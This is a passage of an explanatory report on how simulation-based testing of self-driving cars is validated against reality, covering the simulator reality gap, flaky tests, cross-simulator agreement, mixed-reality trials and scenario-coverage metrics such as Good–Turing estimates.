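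Waymo's comparison therefore supports only a narrow claim, that its car reacted better than an attentive human who was already doing 17 mph at that spot. It doesn't show that a careful human would have been going that fast. Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* He argues that a reasonable driver should expect a child to appear between stopped cars at drop-off time. He also told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

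In Waymo's defence, 17 mph was already well below the limit, and the system may have slowed because of the school, though this is unclear from the statement. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the impact, so a cautious driver might have been going more slowly, but many parents probably drive faster there.

On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A model that starts when the girl comes into view cannot show whether it did. One way to find out would be to measure how fast attentive drivers pass a queue of cars on that street at drop-off time, and start the simulated driver at that speed.

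## Comparing simulated results with real vehicles

In the Chandler study, how well the simulated Waymo braked depended on the simulator. Checking such a result directly requires running the same scenario with a real vehicle, which is dangerous and expensive when the scenario is a crash. Much of the evidence therefore comes from weaker comparisons, in which researchers repeat a test in the same simulator, in a second simulator or with a model car.

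### Four ways for a simulator to be wrong

A simulator can be wrong about perception (what the sensors deliver), vehicle motion (how the car responds to commands), the behaviour of other road users, and timing (how long the computer takes). In the pedestrian example, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops 4.3 m short of a pedestrian who starts walking when the car is 25 m away. The table shows how this margin changes if real conditions are slightly worse than simulated ones.

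| Part of the gap | Difference in reality | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.3 m |
| Perception | The camera detects her 0.2 s later | 1.5 m |
| Vehicle motion | The brakes slow the car at 6 m/s², not 7 m/s² | 2.0 m |
| Behaviour of others | She sets off when the car is 24 m away | 3.3 m |
| Timing | The computer takes 0.1 s longer | 2.9 m |
| All four | | Collision at about 22 km/h |

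No single error changes the verdict here, but together they turn a pass into a crash.

Two errors in a simulator can also cancel each other out. Suppose the simulated camera detects people 0.2 s too late and the simulated brakes are too strong by the amount in the table. At 50 km/h the two errors nearly balance, so a track test at that speed would make the simulator look accurate. At 100 km/h the simulated car would stop 3.6 m short of where the real car stops.

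Researchers have studied the four parts very unevenly. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) mapped 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or reduce the reality gap. Of these, 84 deal only with perception, 21 only with vehicle motion and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. Among the studies that try to reduce the gap, just two model the time the computer needs.

### Running the same test twice

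A simulator that gives different results for the same test cannot match reality every time. Engineers call a test flaky if its result changes between runs with the same scenario and software.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran the end-to-end model TransFuser++ ten times on each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes in CARLA 0.9.15. On 96 routes (43.6%), the number of collisions or other violations differed between runs. This criterion is broader than a switch between pass and fail, since a route with one collision in the first run and two in the second also counts. On 46 routes, the runs produced three or more different results.

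On one motorway route, another car was supposed to cut in. In one run, it pulled ahead of the ego vehicle before cutting in, and a severe crash ended the drive. In another run, the car was still behind when it cut in, and the ego vehicle recovered from a lighter collision and finished the route. Such differences probably grow from tiny ones at the start. On 217 of the 220 routes, the recordings first diverged within the first three sensor readings, so the most likely source is how CARLA sets up a scenario.

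Collisions with other vehicles varied much more than collisions with pedestrians. Osikowicz and colleagues note that a known fault in this version's collision detection may explain some of that variation.

They also tested the simpler simulator MetaDrive, where only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. That experiment used a different driving system and different roads, so comparing the two rates does not show how much more stable MetaDrive is. Earlier, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) had found in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that flaky results were common in two open-source simulators. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) also reports flaky results in 1% to 5% of its tests, depending on how failure is defined, and excludes those tests from its dataset.

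Flaky tests make it harder to compare two versions of a driving system. Suppose a car fails a certain scenario in 30% of runs, and an update doesn't change that rate. If a developer runs each version once, there is a 21% chance that the old version will fail and the new one will pass. The developer would then believe that the update had fixed the fault. If the developer ran each version five times, each would have an 83% chance of failing at least once.

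Real driving also varies, so a simulator that always returns the same result is not necessarily better. Testers can deliberately add variation, for example in sensor noise or pedestrians' walking speed, and control it with a random seed so they can repeat any run. A seed does not control CARLA's accidental variation, and there is no reason to expect that variation to resemble what happens on a real street.

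To debug a driving system, an engineer may only need to reproduce a crash. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the messages between the system's modules during full simulations, then fed the planner its recorded inputs without running the simulator again. This reproduced all 658 collision failures from the original runs and cut reproduction time by 44% to 78%. As with other replays, the recorded inputs no longer fit once a repaired planner would have driven somewhere else.

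### One scenario in two simulators

Rerunning a test in a second simulator can reveal which failures depend on peculiarities of the first. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes an early case where the same search method gave different results for a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators. One, PreScan, concentrates on physics, and the other, Pro-SiVIC, on accurate sensor models. The paper argues that it would be too optimistic to expect results to carry over to the road if they do not carry over to another simulator.

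*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search algorithm that runs each scenario in several simulators and favors scenarios that look dangerous in all of them and get similar scores. This should remove many false alarms, but simulators can share a mistake. For example, if they all assume a dry road, they will all underestimate the stopping distance in rain.

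In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) measured how closely fast simulators agree with detailed ones. The fast ones simplify the car's motion and give the driving software the true positions of other road users. The detailed ones were CARLA, with simulated lidar and fuller physics, and BeamNG.tech, which models how vehicles deform. The team ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator with two driving systems that research groups also use on real cars, Autoware Mini and the motion planner FrenetiX.

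The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these shared verdicts were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When one simulator reported a failure, the other also did in only 6.5% to 25.4% of cases, depending on the driving system and on which simulator's failures were checked against the other's.

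The failure figures matter more than the overall agreement, which would look good even if the fast simulator were useless. A program that reported a pass for every scenario would have agreed with the detailed simulator more often than the fast simulator did, because most of the fast simulator's failures did not occur in the detailed one. It is unclear whether the fast simulators more often missed failures or reported false ones. Sorokin and colleagues write that missed failures were more common, but the precision and recall they report imply the reverse.

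SimFusion, their testing tool, uses the fast simulator only where it expects the two to agree.

1. Before the search, it runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and labels each one "agree" or "disagree".
2. It trains a classifier to predict this label from the scenario's parameters. In the test with a crossing pedestrian, these are the car's speed, the distance at which she sets off and her walking speed. The classifier for this test looks up the seven most similar scenarios in the sample.
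3. An evolutionary search proposes new scenarios. If the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, SimFusion runs the scenario in the fast simulator. Otherwise, it uses the detailed one. If all seven neighbours count equally, at least six of them must have agreed for the fast simulator to get the job.
4. The result guides the next round of the search, whichever simulator produced it.

Sorokin and colleagues gave each method the same search time and repeated every search six times. They counted a failure only if it also occurred in the detailed simulator. The surrogate method in the table skips the simulator when its own predicted score seems reliable.

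| Test | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found the most failures in every test, but predicting agreement seems to explain only part of the gain. In the motorway test, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that picked the simulator at random. Assuming both had the same search time, the random version found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

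SimFusion's passes are much less reliable than its failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that SimFusion had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% failed in the motorway test. A developer could reasonably use SimFusion to collect failures, but should not count its passes as evidence of safety. The confirmed failures still need to be checked against reality, because they were confirmed only in another simulator.

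### A small car in a real room

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared simulation with a physical vehicle. They used a Donkey Car, a small research car with a camera and a depth sensor, on an indoor track about 4 m across. They built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and the room.

The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network that steered from camera images, and they had trained it on nearly 180,000 images from the real track. The modular system grouped the depth sensor's readings into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it. Each system had to stay in its lane and avoid two stationary obstacles.

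Both systems completed every real and simulated run on an easy course. The results differed on a harder course, which had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The table also includes results from a second room with a different track, floor and background.

| Test | Real failures | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
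| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the simulator missed real failures of the modular system and showed failures of the end-to-end system that did not occur in reality. A developer who concluded that the simulator was too hard on cameras, and corrected for that, would have made its results less accurate in the second room, where the end-to-end system passed in simulation but failed in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this mismatch likely arose because the real room looked unfamiliar to the network and the simulator did not reproduce the difference in appearance.

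To find out why the modular system had failed, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the difference between the real and simulated paths shrank from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The planning and control software could evidently handle the course, so the failures came from perception. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was cleaner than the real data.

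The simulated car's motion was wrong too. Its turning radius to the left was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m, while the error to the right was only 0.16 m. The real and simulated verdicts still agreed once the planner had the true obstacle positions, so the turning errors did not explain the failures.

The number of runs is very small. If four failures fell at random among eight real and eight simulated runs, all four would be in real runs or all four in simulated runs about 8% of the time. Chance could therefore explain the modular result, though the ablation makes this less likely. The end-to-end result on the hard course is stronger, since a split of five and none would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. These calculations treat the runs as independent, but repeated simulations of one scenario may be nearly identical.

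The experiment also tested only two of the four parts of the gap. The obstacles stood still, so they could not behave unrealistically. The driving software ran on the same desktop computer in every condition, which made the comparison fair but removed any difference in timing. The car averaged only about 0.6 m/s (2 km/h) in the motion tests, so the results are weak evidence about hard braking at 50 km/h. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that their simulator's graphics were not fully realistic, which may have exaggerated the perception gap. They still expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size cars, though of a different size.

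### Virtual obstacles in real camera images

The same experiment included two conditions that combined simulation and reality. In the vehicle-in-the-loop condition, the real car moved around the room, but its driving software received simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality testing, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added.

In mixed-reality testing, cameras around the room track the car's position 100 times a second, and the simulator moves its virtual car to the same place. The simulator then draws only the obstacle, as seen from that position, and a program pastes it into the real camera image. For the depth sensor, the program compares the real and virtual distance at each pixel and keeps the shorter one, because a nearer object hides whatever is behind it. The driving software responds to the combined data, the real car moves and the cycle repeats.

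| Hard course | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular failures | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end failures | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Using real wheels and motors did little to correct the results while the sensor data remained simulated. The end-to-end system still failed every time, and the modular system hit a different obstacle than in the real runs. In mixed reality, both systems failed as many times as they had in the real runs, and the modular system collided with the same obstacle. Mixed reality also reproduced all three of the end-to-end system's failures in the second room.

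This is encouraging for tests with pedestrians, because a car can brake for a virtual person without putting anyone at risk. But the case was fairly easy, since most of each image was real, including the familiar lane markings and background, and the simulator had to add only a stationary obstacle. A test of whether the camera recognises a person in dark clothing would depend much more on the virtual part of the image.

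The virtual object also has to be in the right place. The outlines of the real and virtual obstacles overlapped by 90% with a single obstacle straight ahead at 1.2 m, but by only 29% with two obstacles to the sides at 1.6 m. Distances are much longer outdoors, where a one-degree error in tracking the car's direction shifts a virtual pedestrian 25 m ahead by 44 cm to one side. This could change the test result if the pedestrian is at the edge of the car's path.

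### Full-size cars

To compare simulation with a full-size car, researchers usually choose scenarios in simulation and repeat them on a track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2020 study with the hesitating pedestrian, is an early example. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle.

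Comparing only the pass/fail results of such tests can be misleading. With Fremont and colleagues' failure threshold of 2.5 m, a distance of 2.4 m in the simulator and 2.6 m on the track would count as a disagreement, even though the two differ by only 20 cm. Two collisions would count as agreement even if one happened at 5 km/h and the other at 40 km/h. Reporting the distances and impact speeds along with the pass/fail results is therefore better.

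Liu and colleagues' closed-road test gives the clearest track result among the later studies covered here. A real car failed most runs of two ScenGE scenarios. The test repeated only scenarios designed to be dangerous, so it cannot show how often a car that passes a scenario in simulation would fail it on a road.

To measure false confidence, testers would have to repeat on a track some scenarios that a car passed in simulation. Suppose the car passes 950 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, and testers repeat 20 of those 950, chosen at random, on a track without a failure. They can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the passes would be failures on the track, which could still be 130 scenarios. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 track tests without a failure.

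Paired tests can also improve an estimate of the real failure rate. Sim2Val, one of the methods that Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss, does this with control variates, a standard statistical technique. The tester runs a random sample of scenarios both on the track and in the simulator, and many more in the simulator alone:

estimated real rate = track rate − β × (simulated rate in the sample − simulated rate overall).

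Suppose the real car fails four of 20 sampled scenarios and the simulated car fails five, including three that the real car also fails. The simulated car fails 15% of a very large number of other scenarios but 25% of the sample, so the sample is evidently harder than average. The factor β measures how strongly a simulated failure predicts a real one, and is 0.53 here. The estimated failure rate for the real car is therefore 20% − 0.53 × (25% − 15%), or about 15%.

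With this much overlap between the real and simulated failures, the 20 track tests are about as informative as 30 without the simulator. If the real and simulated failures were unrelated, β would be close to zero and the simulator would add no information. The method doesn't assume that the simulator is accurate, but it requires real tests of the same software on a representative sample of scenarios.

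Companies with large fleets can best make these comparisons, because they can try to reproduce any recorded drive in a simulator, but their public statements rarely include the results. Waymo, for example, published no comparison of simulated and real verdicts with its claims for its generative world model. The 235-study mapping doesn't supply these results, because it covers only peer-reviewed work, not industrial reports.

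### From a better picture to a different verdict

Realistic images improve a simulated test only if they make the car behave more as it would on the road. A discrepancy between simulation and reality affects the test result only if it changes the car's behaviour enough to change the verdict. If a developer replaces a cartoonish pedestrian with a photographic one and the car brakes at the same moment, the result stays the same. A timing error of 0.1 s is invisible in any image, but it can determine whether the car stops just before a pedestrian or hits her.

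In the small-car experiment, the simulator's images scored about 0.2 on a standard measure of similarity to the real ones, where identical images score 1. Simulated tests gave the right verdict on the end-to-end system on the easy course and the wrong one on the hard course. Both courses used the same kind of graphics, so the image score alone could not have predicted which verdict to trust.

People are poor judges of whether an image is realistic enough for a neural network. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to evidence that real and synthetic images that look alike can produce different internal patterns and responses in a network. A generated image may also look convincing but be wrong, for example by showing a pedestrian who isn't in the scenario. Better images also don't fix other errors in the simulation, such as a driver who never makes way for a merging car or brakes that are too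 strong.

Researchers have rarely tested whether a discrepancy between simulation and reality changes a test's verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues grouped the measurements in the 235 studies they reviewed into sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

| What the studies report | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| At least two of the four families | 61 |
| At least three | 9 |
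| All four | 3 |
| A pass/fail or disengagement rate | 8 |

Even the three studies in the third row may have measured each family separately, without showing that one error caused another, so the mapping does not show how many studies traced the whole chain. The ablation with the small car comes close to tracing it, because the real failures disappeared when the perception error was removed.

A tester can do part of this work before going to a track, by varying one parameter at a time in the simulator until the test result changes. In the pedestrian example with a start distance of 25 m, the car still stops in time if detection takes up to 0.3 s longer, or if the brakes decelerate it at only 5.4 m/s² instead of 7 m/s². Those limits show how accurate the simulator needs to be for this scenario. If track measurements show that the real car brakes at between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s², uncertainty about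 the brakes alone cannot change the result, and the tester can use the remaining track time to measure how quickly the camera detects a pedestrian.

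## Measuring how much of the scenario space has been covered

Even a perfectly accurate simulator tests only the scenarios it is given. Coverage is meant to measure the fraction of possible traffic that those scenarios include, and its meaning depends mostly on the denominator. A developer who reports 95% coverage could mean any of four things.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do the tests span the parameter ranges? | Parts of the ranges tested ÷ parts defined |
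| Do the tests include every known type of scenario? | Types tested ÷ types listed |
| Do the data contain the types that exist on the road? | 1 − (types seen exactly once ÷ observations) |
| Have the tests exercised the system's own behaviour? | Behaviours shown ÷ behaviours defined |

A good score on one measure is weak evidence of a good score on the others. In the pedestrian example, the tests could cover every start distance and walking speed but never include a cyclist.

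### Parameter ranges and their combinations

To measure coverage of a parameter, a tester divides its range into bins and counts the bins that contain at least one run. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports tests in all eight of its bins for the angle of approach. In the pedestrian example, start distances from 10 m to 60 m could form five bins of 10 m. At 50 km/h the car stops easily from 29 m but hits the pedestrian from 20 m. Both distances fall in the same bin, so a single run at 29 m would mark it as covered without revealing the collision.

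Covering combinations of parameter values is a bigger problem. Ten parameters with five values each make 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, scenarios. At 3.6 minutes per run, as in the AV-Fuzzer experiments, running them all would take one simulator 67 years.

In its most common form, combinatorial testing only requires every value of each parameter to appear at least once with every value of each other parameter. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. One run covers 45 of them, so the tester needs at least 1,125 ÷ 45 = 25 runs. The true minimum is higher, because 25 runs are enough for at most six such parameters, but about 50 are enough for ten.

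The 50 runs can miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. Suppose the car fails to detect a pedestrian only when the sun is low, the road is wet and she is wearing dark clothes. The runs include every pair of these conditions, but they cover at most 40% of all possible combinations of three values and at most 8% of combinations of four. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 runs, and covering every combination of four takes at least 625.

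A pair can also count as covered in a run where it made no difference to the outcome. If the pedestrian starts crossing 60 m ahead of the car in the only run with low sun and a wet road, she will be across before the car arrives, whether or not the camera detects her.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes test sets that cover combinations of two or three factors. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, say that most coverage arguments consider no larger combinations. Whether that is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause real driving failures, and there seems to be little published data on this. The invented braking fault in the search example occurred only when three conditions combined: a fast car, a short start distance and a slow pedestrian.

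Koopman gives a more realistic case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let her cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The person, the pole and the sign are all familiar, but the right behaviour depends on how they relate to each other.

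### Known types of scenario

To count types of scenario, a tester needs rules for sorting traffic into them. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, wrote such rules as logical formulas. A stretch of driving counts as a junction, for example, if the car is inside one for at least 80% of the time. The rules form a tree, which excludes some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a road with one lane. Each combination that the tree allows is a scenario class, and

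class coverage = classes observed ÷ classes the tree allows.

Schallau and colleagues recorded 100 five-minute runs of CARLA's own traffic. They treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, which gave them 1,104 hours of driving, and cut those hours into 113,767 segments.

| Features included in the tree | Class coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
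| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and other road users | 48% |
| Everything | 26% |

The recordings are the same in every row. A developer could truthfully report 100% or 26%, depending on how many features the tree includes.

Most of the 1,104 hours repeated common situations. In the fourth row, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three quarters of the segments. In the full tree, 3,702 classes never appeared. Some of them may be impossible, since the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of real classes, so the 26% figure may understate coverage. Because the list of missing classes is too long to read through, Schallau and colleagues also listed pairs of features that never occurred together, such as a stop sign and heavy traffic. A tester could script these combinations directly.

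A yes-or-no feature such as "oncoming traffic" has the same value for one oncoming car as for five. Mühlenstädt and Bause therefore describe a scene as a network in which each link records whether one vehicle follows another, drives alongside it or comes towards it. A program can then search for a particular arrangement of vehicles, however many others are nearby.

### How to reach 100%

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, applied several measures to highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in. They also used 18 tags for details, such as whether a truck was present or another vehicle was changing lane. Their tag coverage asks for at least n examples of each of the 180 combinations of category and tag:

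tag coverage = Σ min(n, examples of the combination) ÷ (180 × n).

With a requirement of n = 10 examples per combination, coverage was 100%, since the rarest combination had 12. With n = 100, nine combinations fell short, four of them with fewer than 20 examples, yet the score calculated from the counts was still about 97%. The average hides the rare combinations that a tester would most want to know about.

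Another of their measures is the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, the ego vehicle was alone or no vehicle near it fitted any of the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the score to 100%. Replacing all ten categories with just two, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would do the same, although neither change adds any new data.

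The researchers distinguish coverage from completeness, which concerns whether the data contain everything relevant. HighD divides vehicles into cars and trucks, with no tag for motorcycles, so a lack of motorcycles cannot lower the coverage score. The study also did not test a driving system, so its percentages describe only the recordings.

### Labelling a fleet's recordings

A company with a large fleet has far more recordings than people can sort by hand. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sorts them quickly and tests it on 90,000 short scenes from the developer Nuro's vehicles. Its list of 68 conflict types, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path, comes from a large American study of ordinary drivers.

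1. A mostly automated program labelled 10,000 scenes. The study treats these as human labels.
2. A large vision-language model learned from 8,000 of them and then labelled the other 80,000 scenes.
3. SCOUT, a much smaller network, learned to reproduce the large model's labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed.

On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false labels, and a perfect score is 1. SCOUT took 7 s per scene, compared with 69 s for the large model.

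Labelling errors too rare to matter elsewhere can make a coverage figure badly wrong, because one false label is enough to fill an empty category. Suppose a certain conflict never happens in 80,000 scenes, but the labelling program wrongly reports it in one of every 10,000. The program will report about eight examples, and the conflict will count as covered. A person should therefore check the scenes in the smallest categories. Even a correct label shows only that the fleet encountered the conflict, not how well the car handled it.

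### What the car did in the test

A test suite can include a listed scenario without testing the behavior the tester intended. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, give the example of a car that should move into a gap between two others. One version of the software changes lane too close to one of them and fails. The next version requires a larger margin than the gap allows, so it stays in its lane and passes. Scenario coverage is unchanged, but the new version's lane change has not been tested. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that testers need new test cases for each new system, and that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing.

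Behaviour coverage would reveal this gap, because the second version never shows a lane change. For instance, SafePlanner's tests of Apollo could exercise 38% of the possible transitions between the planner's "scenes". An end-to-end model has no list of scenes in its code, so the tester has to define behaviours that can be observed from the outside, such as yielding, stopping or swerving.

The most comprehensive recent measure is probably *WM-Cov* (2026), which sorts each run by operational design domain, interaction, level of risk, behaviour, type of failure and whether the run is valid as evidence. It then combines coverage of these six dimensions with coverage of selected pairs, such as behaviour and failure:

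coverage = α × (weighted average over single dimensions) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs).

If a test suite covers 90% of the single categories and 40% of the pairs, it scores 65% when the weight on single categories, α, is 0.5 and 80% when α is 0.8. Reporting the 90% and the 40% separately would be more informative. Counting types of failure as categories may also give a safer car a lower score, because a car that never collides cannot fill the collision category.

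### Estimating what nobody has seen

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. It classifies scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Developers can improve how the car handles known unsafe scenarios or keep the car away from them. Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder to address because nobody has yet encountered or imagined them. Counting the scenarios on a list can't show how many of these remain.

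Statistics can estimate part of it. The Good–Turing rule, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before:

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ observations.

If a fleet has logged 10,000 near misses, and 40 types appear exactly once, the chance that the next near miss will be of a new type is about 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. This is because a near miss picked at random from the log would be new to the rest of the log only if its type appeared nowhere else, which is true of 40 out of 10,000.

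The developer can use the rule without knowing how many types exist. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the rule's mean squared error is at most about 0.62 ÷ n, so the typical error for 10,000 observations is no more than 0.8 percentage points. With only 40 types seen once, the error is probably closer to 0.1 points. But the rule assumes that the next near miss comes from the same traffic as the log, so it does not apply to a new city. The developer also can't use it to predict what the new type will be or how dangerous it will be.

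*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to types of situation seen fewer than a chosen number of times. This is useful because seeing a situation once gives a developer hardly any data on it.

Developers also don't fix the number of observations in advance. If they check the estimate every week and stop testing when it looks low, they will tend to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure, and the bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. The paper tests the bound on records of AI coding agents, not cars. The chance of a new kind of failure is closer to "unknown and unsafe" than the chance of a new kind of traffic situation, since most new situations are probably harmless.

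### Collecting every type

Hauer and colleagues treated the same question as a coupon collector's problem. A child who buys packets of football stickers soon has most of the set but may need many more packets to get the last few. Similarly, a developer can calculate how many scenes to record before every type is likely to have appeared. To allow for unknown types, Hauer and colleagues add an imaginary type with probability p and calculate how many scenes are needed to see every type, including that one, with 95% confidence.

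If the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the number of scenes needed is about 3/p, as in the rule of three, where p is the type's share of all scenes. For a type that makes up one scene in 10,000, the simulations gave about 30,000 scenes. A developer who has recorded that many without finding a new type can be fairly confident that no single missing type is that common.

Many rarer types could still be missing, and together they may matter. For example, 1,000 types that each make up one scene in 100,000 would together make up 1% of traffic. After 50,000 scenes, about 600 of them would not have appeared, and about 300 would have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing rule would estimate the share of traffic made up of missing types as 300 ÷ 50,000 = 0.6%, which matches the true share.

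The number of scenes needed also depends on how finely the developer divides traffic into types. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to sort highD scenes into categories, then calculated how many scenes it would take to see every category, plus a hypothetical one that makes up one scene in 1,000.

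| Categories | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The network had learned from 9,841 scenes, so this dataset is complete with 64 categories and far from complete with 128. Roßberg and colleagues say there is no reliable way yet to choose the right number of categories. Their network also assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, even if the scene is of an entirely new kind.

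Hauer and colleagues warn that their method assumes the scenes are independent, which successive scenes from one drive are not. They also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the types of scenario that occur in the mountains.

### Fixing surprises one at a time

Many developers improve a car by driving it and fixing whatever goes wrong. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argued that this may barely work if the tail is heavy, meaning that very rare events make up a large share of the total. He compared two cars that each drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

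| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | Very many | 1.01 million |

The fourth row is not in Koopman's slides, but it follows from his numbers, and developers can use it to tell which car they have. Both cars fail at the same rate during the test. But 99% of the second car's surprises were of a kind seen only once, so by the Good–Turing rule its next surprise will almost certainly be of a new kind.

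The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on whether real driving resembles the second column. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on a slide about the real world. A mixture seems more likely than either extreme. If half of the surprises came from 100 kinds and half from 100,000, progress would look excellent after the first billion miles of testing and fixing, which would double the distance between surprises to two million miles, but the next billion would barely change it.

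The calculation also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If a car learns to stop for a mattress on the road, it may also stop for a sofa. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member fixes the whole family. The car would then meet 63% of the families during the test, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million. Koopman accepted in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help.

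Experiments in simulators suggest that driving models generalise somewhat but unevenly. Training against CAT's attacks also helped on new scenes, but in the Fail2Drive tests PlanT 2.0 failed at construction sites once the cones were removed. Surprises that an engineer would obviously group together may therefore not be one group for the model. One definition that Li, Hays and colleagues allow avoids this problem by counting a failure as new only if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. A developer who counted failures this way would measure how far fixes generalise, which is the number required for Koopman's argument.

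A third assumption, that every fix works, favours the developer, and Koopman now doubts it. He cites a March 2026 report that efforts to train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses had not worked. He also suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove, though he calls this speculation. If some fixes fail or create new faults, progress will be slower than in the table.

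Finally, a car can avoid a crash in an unexpected situation if it detects that something is wrong and slows down or asks for help. Koopman sees remote human assistants as the industry's real answer to the long tail. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and he estimates that the assistant may take tens of seconds to understand the situation, which is fast enough for a flooded street but much too slow when a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead.

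Koopman's current definition of an edge case is less helpful. He counts any mistake by a car without an equipment defect as an edge case, reasoning that the car's training must have been lacking. This makes it true by definition that edge cases cause the mistakes, so no evidence could count against that claim. His argument about the tail doesn't need this definition, only the frequencies, which a fleet can measure.

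### Whether more coverage finds more failures

Broader tests do not always find more failures. Suppose 90% of possible scenarios are on straight roads and 10% are at junctions, and a tester can do 100 runs. Picking scenarios at random gives about 90 runs on straight roads, while aiming for even coverage gives 50 of each type.

| Where the car fails | Chance of finding a failure, random | Chance of finding a failure, even coverage |
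|---|---|---|
| In 1% of junction scenarios | 10% | 40% |
| In 1% of straight-road scenarios | 60% | 40% |

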